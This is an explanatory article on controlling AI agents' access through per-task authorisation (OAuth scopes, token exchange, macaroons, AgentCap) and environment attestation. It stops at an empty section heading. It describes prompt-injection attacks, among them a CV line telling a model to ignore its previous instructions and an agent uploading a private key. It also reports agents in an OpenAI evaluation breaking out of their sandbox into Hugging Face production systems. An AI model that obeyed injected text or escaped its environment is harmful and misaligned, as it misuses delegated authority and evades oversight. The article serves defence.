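# Access control for AI agents: per-task authorisation and environment attestation

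## How an AI agent gets access to a system, and what can go wrong

In computer security, access control determines who may use which systems and what they may do there. For most of its history, it has dealt with people who log in and programs whose behaviour a developer fixed in advance. AI agents, which use a language model to choose their own actions, fit neither case well. An organisation can control an agent's access by granting permission separately for each task, or by verifying which software is running, and on which machine, before trusting the agent.

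### The agent loop

An agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it finishes a task. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It treats the agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, such as a container or a process, that can hold its own identity. On this view, the agent is the program around the model. The program holds the credentials, opens the connections and sends the requests, while the model only produces text.

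Suppose a retailer's support staff use a customer-service agent. A customer writes in to ask for money back, and an employee gives the agent the task of refunding £40 on order 1187. The task also involves the company that hosts the agent's language model, an orders service that keeps the purchase records, a payments service that can send money, and an authorisation server that issues permissions for both services.

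The agent's software first sends the model the task, the customer's message and a description of the available tools. The model returns a proposed tool call, here a request to look up order 1187. The software attaches a credential and sends the call to the orders service, which checks the credential and either answers or refuses. The software adds the answer to the text gathered so far and sends it all to the model again. The model then proposes a £40 refund, which the payments service separately approves or refuses. The loop stops when the model's output, or a rule in the software, marks the task as complete. Kasselman and colleagues say that the model must never have access to the credentials, because an attacker who can manipulate the model could then extract or use them.

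### Identity, permission and OAuth

Four terms describe what happens between the agent and the services. Identification gives the agent a unique name. Authentication proves, usually with a cryptographic key, that whoever presents the name has a right to it. Authorisation is the decision about what that party may do. Even after a payments service has authenticated an agent, there may be no good reason to let it send money. In delegation, a user gives the agent some of their authority, and the agent then acts on their behalf.

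For authorisation and delegation, Kasselman and colleagues rely on OAuth, a widely used framework for letting one application reach a person's data in another. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of OAuth's next version, explains that before OAuth, users gave applications their passwords. The application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password. Under OAuth, the application instead receives an access token, a credential with a limited lifetime and a limited scope, meaning the set of actions and resources it permits.

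OAuth has four roles. The user (the "resource owner" in the specification) can grant access; the client is the application that requests it; the authorisation server issues tokens; and the resource server hosts the resources that the tokens give access to. In the refund example, the employee is the user, provided the retailer has given support staff the power to approve refunds. The agent is the client, and the orders and payments services are resource servers.

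A typical flow starts when the agent asks for access and the authorisation server has the employee log in and approve the request. The agent receives a temporary code as proof of the approval. It then authenticates itself to the authorisation server and exchanges the code for an access token, which it sends to the payments service with its request. The payments service validates the token and, if it passes, carries out the request. In a common token format, one field names the agent and another names the user, so the service can tell who is acting and for whom. An agent that isn't acting for a user can also obtain a token in its own name.

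OAuth leaves user authentication to companion standards such as OpenID Connect. It also leaves each authorisation server to define its own scope values, so a scope called "refunds" might cover one refund or every refund the retailer could ever make.

The simplest access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A sender-constrained token works only if the holder also proves it has a matching private key. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens because a thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it.

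### Why agents strain these arrangements

OAuth makes the main access decision when the authorisation server creates a token. After that, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, the resource server only has to validate the token, not evaluate the policy again. This suits a budgeting application that only ever reads bank transactions. An agent, however, chooses its actions at run time, based on an instruction in ordinary language and whatever it has read since. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a consultation paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. A developer who cannot say which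 permissions an agent will require is tempted to grant every permission it might need.

This problem is worse when one agent serves a whole department, because its access has to cover what any of its users could need. Booth and colleagues ask how sensitive data becomes once an agent has combined it from several sources, and whether the person who asked the question has a right to the combined answer. An employee who is allowed to see delivery addresses but not payment histories could get both from an agent that reads both, unless something checks the employee's rights as well as the agent's.

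The difficulty with the least precedent in ordinary software is that text from strangers can change what an agent does.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A support agent has to read customers' messages, and customers can write anything in them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so.

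SQL injection is a similar fault in databases, where text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives a single run of text and predicts what comes next, and developers can only train or prompt it to give less weight to instructions that appear in the wrong place. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

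The success rate of these attacks varies widely between models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by planting instructions in the files, configuration settings and terminal output that agents meet during long computing tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a private key because a comment in a script instructed it to. The mean success rate was 19.6 per cent, and the rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent. Many of the models were small or old, so the mean is a poor guide to the best current ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which show no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's figures also include a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus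 4.8.

That is a large improvement, but 2 per cent is still useful to an attacker who can put the same text in front of thousands of agents at almost no cost. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler has already found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

An injected instruction can do little harm unless the agent has authority worth misusing. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its own authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the term. A compiler on a commercial timesharing system had permission to write files in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the system's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user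 named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the person running it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy proposed capabilities as the solution. For each file, the compiler would receive a single object that both identified the file and granted permission to write to it, so a user could never use the compiler's licence to write to a file just by naming it.

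An agent that reads a stranger's message while holding an employee's permissions is in much the same position as the compiler. The compiler followed fixed rules that its designers could change, but a language model has no internal rule that separates the employee's wishes from the stranger's. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do.

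### Four failures

A successful prompt injection lets an attacker steer an agent without changing its software or credentials. The hijacked agent's requests still come from the right program on the right machine with a valid token, but they serve the attacker's purpose.

Someone who steals an agent's token can present it from another computer, even if the agent is working correctly or isn't running at all. Kasselman and colleagues describe how this can happen when the small services behind a tool pass an access token among themselves. A copy ends up in a log file or a crash dump, and an attacker who finds it there starts a new transaction for a larger amount. They also warn against static API keys, fixed strings that many services accept as a login, because such keys tend to be long-lived, aren't cryptographically tied to any particular agent and are awkward to replace.

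Another problem is that the software or its host may have been altered, so the program making the request is no longer the one the organisation approved. Someone with access to the build process may have swapped a library, or someone with control of the machine may have changed the agent's code or configuration. A hijacked agent can also cause such changes. Nguyen and colleagues include ten attack scenarios aimed at the software supply chain, in which injected text directs the agent to, for example, poison a source of software packages or introduce an unverified program.

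An agent with overly broad permissions can cause harm without any attacker. If its token covers every customer's records, a model that misreads an account number can change the wrong customer's. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) say that developers commonly give the main agent one broad bearer credential, pass it unchanged to any helper agents and tools, and leave the model to judge which actions are proper. They examined four popular ways of building or connecting agents. Three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in means of confining an agent's permissions, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, had a partial one. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this field, and they ran only LangGraph, judging the rest from code and documentation. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen also don't claim to be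 authorisation systems, but the comparison does show that a developer who accepts their defaults gets no limits on an agent's permissions.

One of these failures can lead to another. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises a case in which researchers at Zenity Labs hijacked one publicly accessible agent on an Amazon platform and obtained its credentials. Because the default role was too broad, they could then reach every other agent on that platform in the same account and region.

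### Two questions

Per-task authorisation gives an AI agent permission to do one task. The permission covers only the actions and resources the task needs, and it ends when the task ends.

Environment attestation is signed evidence about the software, hardware or platform on which an agent runs. Someone who relies on the agent checks this evidence. Kasselman and colleagues use a wider term, posture assessment, for the evaluation of any signals about an agent and its surroundings. These signals include evidence from secure hardware, measurements of software integrity, the agent's configuration and location, and its operator's unsupported assertions. An unsigned assertion may be a useful signal, but it is not attestation.

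The two questions also come up at different times. In the arrangement Kasselman and colleagues describe, the posture check happens when an agent first receives its credential and again at renewal. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identity the credential carries and how long it lasts. The question about the task comes later, when the agent seeks access to a particular service. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other. For example, unmodified software on a sound machine can request a payment that nobody wanted, and a program that someone has tampered with can request a payment that the task calls for.

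## The case for authorising each task

People who favour per-task authorisation argue that it limits what a hijacked agent can do. Checking the agent's identity won't stop it from sending money to the wrong person, but narrowing its permissions might. If the retailer's agent can only refund £40 on order 1187, an injected instruction to refund £400 on another order will fail at the payments service, even if the attacker fully controls the model.

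Dantuluri and Sundi turn this into a standard for judging whole systems. Under their standard, a system fails if an attacker who controls everything the model outputs can make the agent exceed the authority that somebody explicitly delegated to it. In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) describe the usual fault as merging the choice of an action with the decision to allow it. When an agent holds a credential that lasts all session, choosing an action is enough to carry it out. They would let the model propose any action and have separate software decide whether it goes ahead.

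An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, cites an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents had the legitimate goal of solving a benchmark. They broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of anything that would help. AGNTCY blames the practice of giving authority to the agent rather than to the task. This argument is only partly persuasive, because an agent that exploits a flaw bypasses the authorisation system, and narrower permissions would have limited only what it could do with its credentials.

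Agents usually keep their authority from one task to the next, an arrangement AGNTCY calls standing authority. Supporters of per-task authorisation want to replace it.

### Least privilege and capabilities

The principle of least privilege predates AI agents. Developers have usually applied it by giving each program a fixed set of permissions for as long as it is installed, which works well for payroll software that does the same thing every month. An AI support agent, however, might issue a refund and then correct an address five minutes later. Any fixed set of permissions that covers both jobs is too broad for either, so supporters of per-task authorisation apply the principle to each task instead. Dantuluri and Sundi combine least privilege with complete mediation, the rule that every request must pass a checkpoint that the requester cannot bypass.

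The other source of per-task authorisation is the capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. In most systems, a service looks up who is asking and what that party may do. The agent's authority is then "ambient", meaning it applies to every request the agent makes, whatever the reason. A capability cannot be forged and covers only the resource it names, so an agent with one only for order 1187 cannot access order 1188 when a stranger's message mentions it.

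A capability still permits the same action whoever wants it and whatever their reason. If the attacker happens to want a £40 refund on order 1187, the agent can use its capability to issue that refund for the attacker just as it could for the employee. Matching authority to the task reduces what a confused agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the confusion.

### Operators and operations

OAuth lets a user grant limited permissions, but *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth scopes describe the wrong thing. A typical scope names an operator, which is a kind of action such as a transfer, whereas a user's task implies operations, which are actions with their details, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob.

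When someone asks an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can only check the agent's scope, meaning whether it may make transfers. The bank doesn't know what amount or recipient the person approved, or that they approved only one transfer. Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the operator but changed the details, and all of them passed a scope check. This result follows from the definition of a scope, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

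One problem with defining finer scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", is the number of combinations. A retailer with 10,000 open orders and refunds of up to £500, counted in pence, would need 500 million scopes to give each possible refund its own. It could group the amounts into bands, but a scope for refunds of up to £50 would let an agent assigned a £40 refund pay out £49.99.

Other values don't exist when the user gives approval. Sharma and colleagues use the example of paying a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase can't know the right amount until Citi reports the balance while the agent is working, so nobody could have written that amount into a scope beforehand.

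Asking the user to confirm every call with its actual values would solve this in principle, but Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't usefully check a stream of low-level tool calls, and so turn on automatic approval. They propose treating the task itself as the authorisation. In their system, PAuth, each service works out which calls the task implies. They model this on the escrow company in a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company pays the inspector and the seller as the contract requires, without asking the buyer to approve each payment. After the sale closes, the company has no right to take more of the buyer's money.

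They also separate authorisation from standing access-control policy. An administrator may cap an agent's spending at $500 per transaction, but an agent whose user asked for a $100 payment should not pay $499. The cap doesn't describe what this user wanted, but it is still useful because it holds even when a user approves something foolish.

### Short-lived tokens and detailed requests

The least precise form of per-task authorisation is an ordinary OAuth token with a narrow scope and a short life. An agent might receive the scope "refunds" for five minutes. Developers can issue such tokens with software they already have, and the expiry limits how long a mistake can continue. But Suresh and Gao point out that an expiry time or a rate limit can't distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limits. In one of their scenarios, a control that checked only lifetime and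 number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) extends OAuth to include the missing details, using a field called `authorization_details` for structured data. In the paper's example, a client asks for permission to pay €123.50 to Merchant A and includes the merchant's account number. The authorisation server shows the user these details and asks for consent. It then makes the approved details available to the payment service, usually inside the token, and the service enforces them. The retailer's agent could request permission to refund £40 on order 1187, and the payments service would refuse anything else.

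Developers have to be careful with the format, because each object requests every combination of the values it lists. Listing "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations, so a client that only needs to read contacts and write photos must send two separate objects.

Each service also defines its own types of detail, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. When one agent passes work to another, the authorisation server therefore needs rules written for that type to confirm that the second agent is asking for less access than the first already has. Clients also have no standard way to discover which details a service requires. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes published descriptions of each type and an error response that identifies what was missing.

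Sharma and colleagues think this extension fails for the same reasons as finer scopes, and that it also adds a confirmation for every call. They are partly right. Once the amount is a field that can hold any number, nobody has to list the possible amounts in advance, so the objections about combinations and bands are much weaker. A single request can also contain several objects, so one approval can cover a short task whose steps are known. The objection about run-time values still applies. Lodderstedt and colleagues let the authorisation server fill in details during approval, for example when the user picks which accounts to share, but that only helps with values somebody can supply at that moment.

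### Passing authority along

A single refund may involve several programs. The main agent might hand part of the job to a helper agent, and the payments service might call a fraud checker and a ledger. If each program forwards the token it received, the last program has as much authority as the first.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues specify an alternative in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A program sends the authorisation server the token it received, authenticates itself and names the service it needs to call next. The server checks its policy and issues a new token for that service, which can grant less access than the old one. In their example, the new token lasts one minute.

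The exchange can use either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the receiving service can't tell that another program is involved. In delegation, the token also contains an "actor" field that identifies the program acting on the user's behalf. Actor fields can nest, so a token could show that a helper agent is acting now and the main agent acted before it. Services may keep that history for their records, but Jones and colleagues require them to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields.

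Token exchange allows the new token to carry narrower authority but doesn't require it. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second. Whether authority ends with the task therefore depends on how each organisation configures its server. Developers also record actors inconsistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules because existing standards don't settle how the actor field should be used across different kinds of token.

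Transaction tokens go further by fixing the details of one request as it travels through an organisation's internal services. In the scheme described in *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an outside request arrives with an ordinary access token, which the service at the boundary sends to a central token service along with the details of the request. The token service returns a signed transaction token containing a unique transaction number, a narrow statement of purpose and any details that must not change. Every internal service receives this same token and can detect any alteration. The paper's example token authorises the purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes.

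This would help with the leak described earlier, in which an attacker finds a token in a log and starts a larger transaction. If the log holds a transaction token for a £40 refund, the attacker can't raise the amount without invalidating the signature, but they can still resend the token before it expires. A service can prevent that by remembering transaction numbers and refusing repeats, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues admit that this isn't always feasible when many copies of a service run without shared memory.

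Transaction tokens also protect a request only after it has arrived. If a hijacked agent holds a broad access token and asks for a £400 refund, the token service may well issue a valid transaction token for £400, so the agent's own permissions still have to be narrow. The design is close to becoming a standard. The working group has reached consensus on the draft and aims to submit it to the steering group in December 2026.

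*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that records which agents took part. The token would name the agent that started the chain and the one acting now, and would count the handovers between them. At each handover, the receiving agent requests a replacement token, which keeps the same user and original agent and raises the count by one. Its scope can shrink but not grow. A token service could refuse to continue past a set number of handovers, which would stop agents from passing a job around in a loop. If an agent forwards its old token without requesting a replacement, the count will be too low.

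Raut's May 2026 draft is an individual proposal rather than a working group document. It is unclear how it would fit with the main draft, because the July 2026 version of the main draft requires services to forward transaction tokens unchanged.

AGNTCY shows how some of these parts might combine. Agent2Agent, a protocol for handing work between agents, lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation, but it doesn't specify what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY sketches a token that would contain the task's identifier, the chain of actors and a set of authorisation details, such as permission to restart one named service. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. Its current "task-based access control" enforces a list of tools that each agent may call, which is standing authority.

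### Starting with no permissions

While a token carries a permission, a policy engine keeps permissions in a central store that a service checks whenever an agent makes a call. OpenFGA, an open-source policy engine, has a published model for agents in which every agent starts with no permissions.

When a task begins, the application writes short records into the store, each linking a party, a relation and an object. For example, one record could let task 2 send messages to a particular Slack channel, while another lets task 1 post to any channel. A record can expire after a fixed period or limit the number of calls, but the application has to supply the current time or call count at each check. The engine can also require the calling agent to belong to the task, so that other agents can't use the task's permissions.

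A helper agent also starts with no permissions. The developer can assign it the existing task, with all its permissions, or create a new task with fewer. When the job is finished, the application deletes the task's records, so the next permission check fails. This is an advantage over a token that a service verifies by its signature alone, which keeps working until it expires unless someone distributes lists of cancelled tokens.

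OpenFGA advises developers to check the user's own rights separately, which addresses the problem of employees using an agent to see records they couldn't open themselves. But the model relies on the application to clean up after each task. It also allows two wider grants, one for a whole session and one that persists across sessions. A user who clicks "always allow" creates the second, which gives the agent standing authority again.

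### Tokens that can only become narrower

With token exchange or a policy engine, an agent has to go back to a central service to give a helper less authority than the agent holds. Some capability tokens let the agent restrict the helper's authority itself, in a way the helper cannot undo.

The best-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons* as an improvement on web cookies. Cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon is a similar token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats.

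It relies on a keyed hash called HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code or work backwards from the code to the key. The service that issues the macaroon holds a secret key *k* and computes:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second caveat)

Each code is the key for the next, and the token contains only the identifier, the caveats and the latest code. Suppose an agent holds a macaroon for refunds with the caveat "at most £100", and so holds s₁. It adds "only order 1187", computes s₂ and gives the new macaroon to a helper. The helper could add a further caveat, such as an expiry time, by using s₂ as the key. It would need s₁ to remove the order caveat, and it can't recover s₁ from s₂. When the helper presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from *k*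 and checks that every caveat holds.

An agent can add a caveat to a macaroon without contacting the service, which suits long chains of helpers. However, a service needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create one. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without being able to issue it. Dantuluri and Sundi consider both formats well suited to agents that delegate.

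Macaroons can work alongside OAuth. Madden (2024) explains that caveats can carry standard OAuth fields such as scope and expiry, and that the earliest expiry time in the token applies. In Madden's view, the main argument against macaroons is that they have no standard, and few people like the library that many projects use in place of one.

### AgentCap

Suresh and Gao's AgentCap system applies these ideas to individual tool calls. Each time the model proposes a call, the agent's software sends it to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it issues a signed token, which a gateway checks before forwarding the call to the tool.

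The token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose. It contains an issue time, an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls it permits. It also contains a token number, the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token, any permissions the agent had to obtain first, the combinations of permissions the agent is forbidden to hold, and a reference to the audit record of the decision.

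An agent can pass a token to a helper under fixed rules. If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further handovers allowed, a child token (marked with a dash) must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose the main agent may read order records ten times before 10:05, and allows two handovers:

| Holder | Permission | Calls | Expires | Handovers left |
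|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Read order records | 10 | 10:05 | 2 |
| Helper | Read order records | 4 | 10:03 | 1 |
| Helper's helper | Read order records | 1 | 10:02 | 0 |

The last agent can make one call and can't pass the token on. If the first helper had requested twelve calls, AgentCap would have rejected the request as malformed. The gateway checks every link back to the original token before it accepts a delegated call, including whether anyone has revoked a token in the chain.

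These rules are stricter than a macaroon's because a child token must keep the same action and resource, so the main agent can't narrow "order records" to "order 1187" for its helper. They are looser because the limit on calls applies to each child separately, which on its own wouldn't stop a parent with ten calls from giving ten to each of three helpers. An organisation that wants to cap the total would have to count the helpers' calls against the parent's limit as well.

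The policy for sending money in Suresh and Gao's banking example shows how narrow a permission can be. The token allows one call and lasts 30 seconds. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and must state one of two approved purposes. This statement ties the token to one purpose, but it isn't evidence of good intent because the model supplies it. The check on the recipient gives stronger protection. AgentCap records where each value came from, and refuses a payment if the recipient's details appear only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read. It accepts a recipient the user named, even if the name also appears in that document.

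Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after every refusal or abnormal result. By default, AgentCap removes an agent's permissions to change data after two such events and isolates the agent after three. But the banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would stop the agent from making payments until it had produced about 80 normal results. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use injected text to provoke that refusal and block payments.

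Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. They ran each collection with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, first without AgentCap and then with it.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
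|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Successful attacks fell substantially in every row. The drawback, that agents complete fewer tasks, is clearer when nobody is attacking, which is presumably most of the time. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 3.9 and 2.0 points respectively. AgentCap gives the agent the reason for each refusal so that it can try another approach, but some legitimate work still fails.

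A comparison of AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes the policy for each task, suggests that careful policies matter a great deal. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the two systems stopped about as many attacks, but agents under attack completed 74.88 per cent of user tasks with AgentCap and 59.64 per cent with Progent. Progent's policies often limited a call to the values the model expected, which blocked legitimate calls with other values.

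Suresh and Gao had an advantage because they wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the tests' own tool and task descriptions. An organisation with a less predictable workload would find such policies harder to write. Suresh and Gao did fix the policies before the runs began, and included no rules aimed at particular attack texts. However, they ran each test only once, and didn't test AgentCap against attackers who study it and adapt.

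The zeros for GPT-5.4 also need careful interpretation. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used details that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. Those gaps are in the policy, so they were probably still there when GPT-5.4 ran, and that model never proposed a call that exploited one. Other successful attacks on GPT-4o only aimed to make the agent write something misleading in its reply, which involves no tool call for AgentCap to refuse.

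### Where the check must sit

An instruction in the agent's prompt never to refund more than £50 is not an authorisation control. The model may follow it, but an attacker who controls the model's output can bypass it. Dantuluri and Sundi regard enforcement outside the model as the requirement that makes all the others achievable.

Researchers built a small broker that sits between agents and tools, and tested it in 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked helper could reach every action when agents passed a broad token along, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The size of this reduction depends on how many actions the researchers included and how small they made the tasks. The more useful finding is that each system the organisation adds extends the reach of an unconfined helper but not that of a confined one.

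A gateway like AgentCap's lets an organisation enforce its policy in one place without changing the tools. The checks add little delay. Each one that Suresh and Gao timed took a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds. But the gateway must be the agent's only route to the tools. If the agent's machine also stores an API key for the payments service, a hijacked agent that can run its own commands could use the key to bypass the gateway. The tools' credentials therefore belong behind the gateway, where the agent can't reach them.

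The service itself can also run the check. A payments service has information that a gateway may not, such as whether order 1187 has already been refunded. Sharma and colleagues put the check in the service because the service stands to lose, and it has no reason to trust the agent even if the user does. The gateway and the service can both run checks, and a service that handles money has good reason to keep its own even behind a gateway.

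A gateway can check a Model Context Protocol request against a policy because the request names the tool. Under Agent2Agent, as AGNTCY explains, one agent sends another a message in ordinary language, and no field states which operation it wants, so the gateway has no named operation to check. AGNTCY suggests that the sender could declare the operation in an added field. Because a hijacked sender could declare anything, the declaration may only narrow the sender's existing permissions, and the receiving agent must still apply its own policy to the work it actually performs.

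The check is itself software running on a machine, wherever it sits. Suresh and Gao assume that nobody has tampered with AgentCap's policy engine, its gateway or the part that intercepts the agent's calls, and that its signing keys are safe. An attacker who replaced the gateway could let every call through, regardless of what the tokens permitted.

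## The case for verifying the environment

The case for environment attestation starts with attackers who replace an agent's software instead of tricking the agent. A credential shows which agent an organisation issued it to, but not whether that agent still runs the approved code or whether anyone has tampered with the machine. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an agent can present a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model on altered infrastructure.

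Suppose an attacker gains administrator access to the retailer's server and replaces the support agent with a lookalike. The new program has the same name and can use the same private key, so the authorisation server can't distinguish it from the original. When an employee assigns it the £40 refund, it receives a narrow permission and can't exceed it. But it can copy every customer message and order record it handles, and report success to the employee. Sender-constrained tokens don't help, because the attacker controls the machine that holds the key.

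The agent's own logs don't help much either. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) says of such self-reports that "the witness is also the suspect". A signature on a log shows that someone with the agent's key wrote it, and the lookalike has that key. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), code signing ties a program to its publisher before the program runs, but doesn't show that the program produced a particular output later. Supporters of attestation therefore want evidence about what is running, from a source that the running software cannot alter.

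### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets one computer check the state of another before dealing with it. The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document also known as RFC 9334. It defines these roles, among others:

| Role | What it does | In the refund example |
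|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server running the support agent |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | A checking service that the retailer runs or buys |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's answer to decide whether to deal with the attester | The payments service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign reliably | The maker of the server's processor |
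| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | The team that builds the agent |

Attestation starts when the server loads the agent. A separate component takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software or its configuration. Changing even one character of the code produces a different hash. The measuring component must be isolated from the software it measures, because an altered agent could otherwise report the original agent's hash.

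Something also has to measure the layers below the agent. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could in turn measure an application. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to accept the manufacturer's endorsement of it.

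The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable value that it uses only once. The server adds the nonce to its measurements and signs both with an attestation key. An attacker who recorded last month's report can't reuse it, because it contains the wrong nonce. Timestamps can also show that a report is recent, but many secure hardware environments have no trusted clock of their own. A third method is to send both sides a new identifier at regular intervals.

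A correct nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The server may have taken the measurement when it started up weeks ago, and the agent's memory may have changed since.

The verifier then checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values. A match shows that the server loaded software somebody had approved. If that software already contained a malicious library when the build team recorded its hash, the measurements will still match.

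Finally, the verifier signs an attestation result, which can be a pass or fail, or a longer description. The payments service can then rely on one verifier, without having to support the evidence format of every chip manufacturer. By default, the service treats the server as non-compliant until it receives a satisfactory result.

The result can reach the payments service by two routes. In the "passport" model, the server collects a result from the verifier and shows it to any service that asks. In the "background-check" model, the server gives its raw evidence to the payments service, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when an agent calls many services, but each service has to decide how old a result it will accept.

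A good attestation result doesn't establish whose machine it is. An attacker could buy the same model of server, install an exact copy of the retailer's agent and pass every comparison. Birkholz and colleagues make this point about office networks, where a company may want to admit only its own laptops, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The relying party therefore also needs something specific to the device or its user, such as a public key.

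### The Entity Attestation Token

RFC 9334 leaves the format of evidence and results open. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, defines a common one. An EAT is a message containing claims about an entity, which can be a device or a piece of hardware or software. It uses the same token format as many OAuth systems, or a compact binary equivalent, and must be protected against forgery and alteration.

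The simplest example of an attestation contains a nonce, a unique device number, a manufacturer number, and the software's name and version. Other fields can hold software measurements, a location or the state of the device's debugging tools. The debugging field has five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". This field may matter a great deal to a relying party, because someone with a debugger can change a program after the machine has measured it.

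The same format can carry both evidence and results. A token used as evidence might contain the hashes that the server computed. One used for results might record whether each comparison with a reference value succeeded, failed, didn't run or had no measurement to compare. Lundblade and colleagues also allow for partial trust, such as accepting payments only up to a limit. The payments service could accept refunds of up to £50 from a server with an incomplete result and require a full match for larger ones.

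The standard sets no minimum level of security. One device may keep its attestation key in a chip built to resist physical attack, while another protects its key with ordinary software. Both can produce valid tokens, so the relying party has to find out how each device protects its key.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes additional claims about a model's integrity, the origin of its training data and the agent's data-access policy. A machine can hash a model's weights to support a claim about integrity, but it can't work out from the weights which training data the developer used, so a claim about training data is only as reliable as whoever makes it.

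### Grades of evidence

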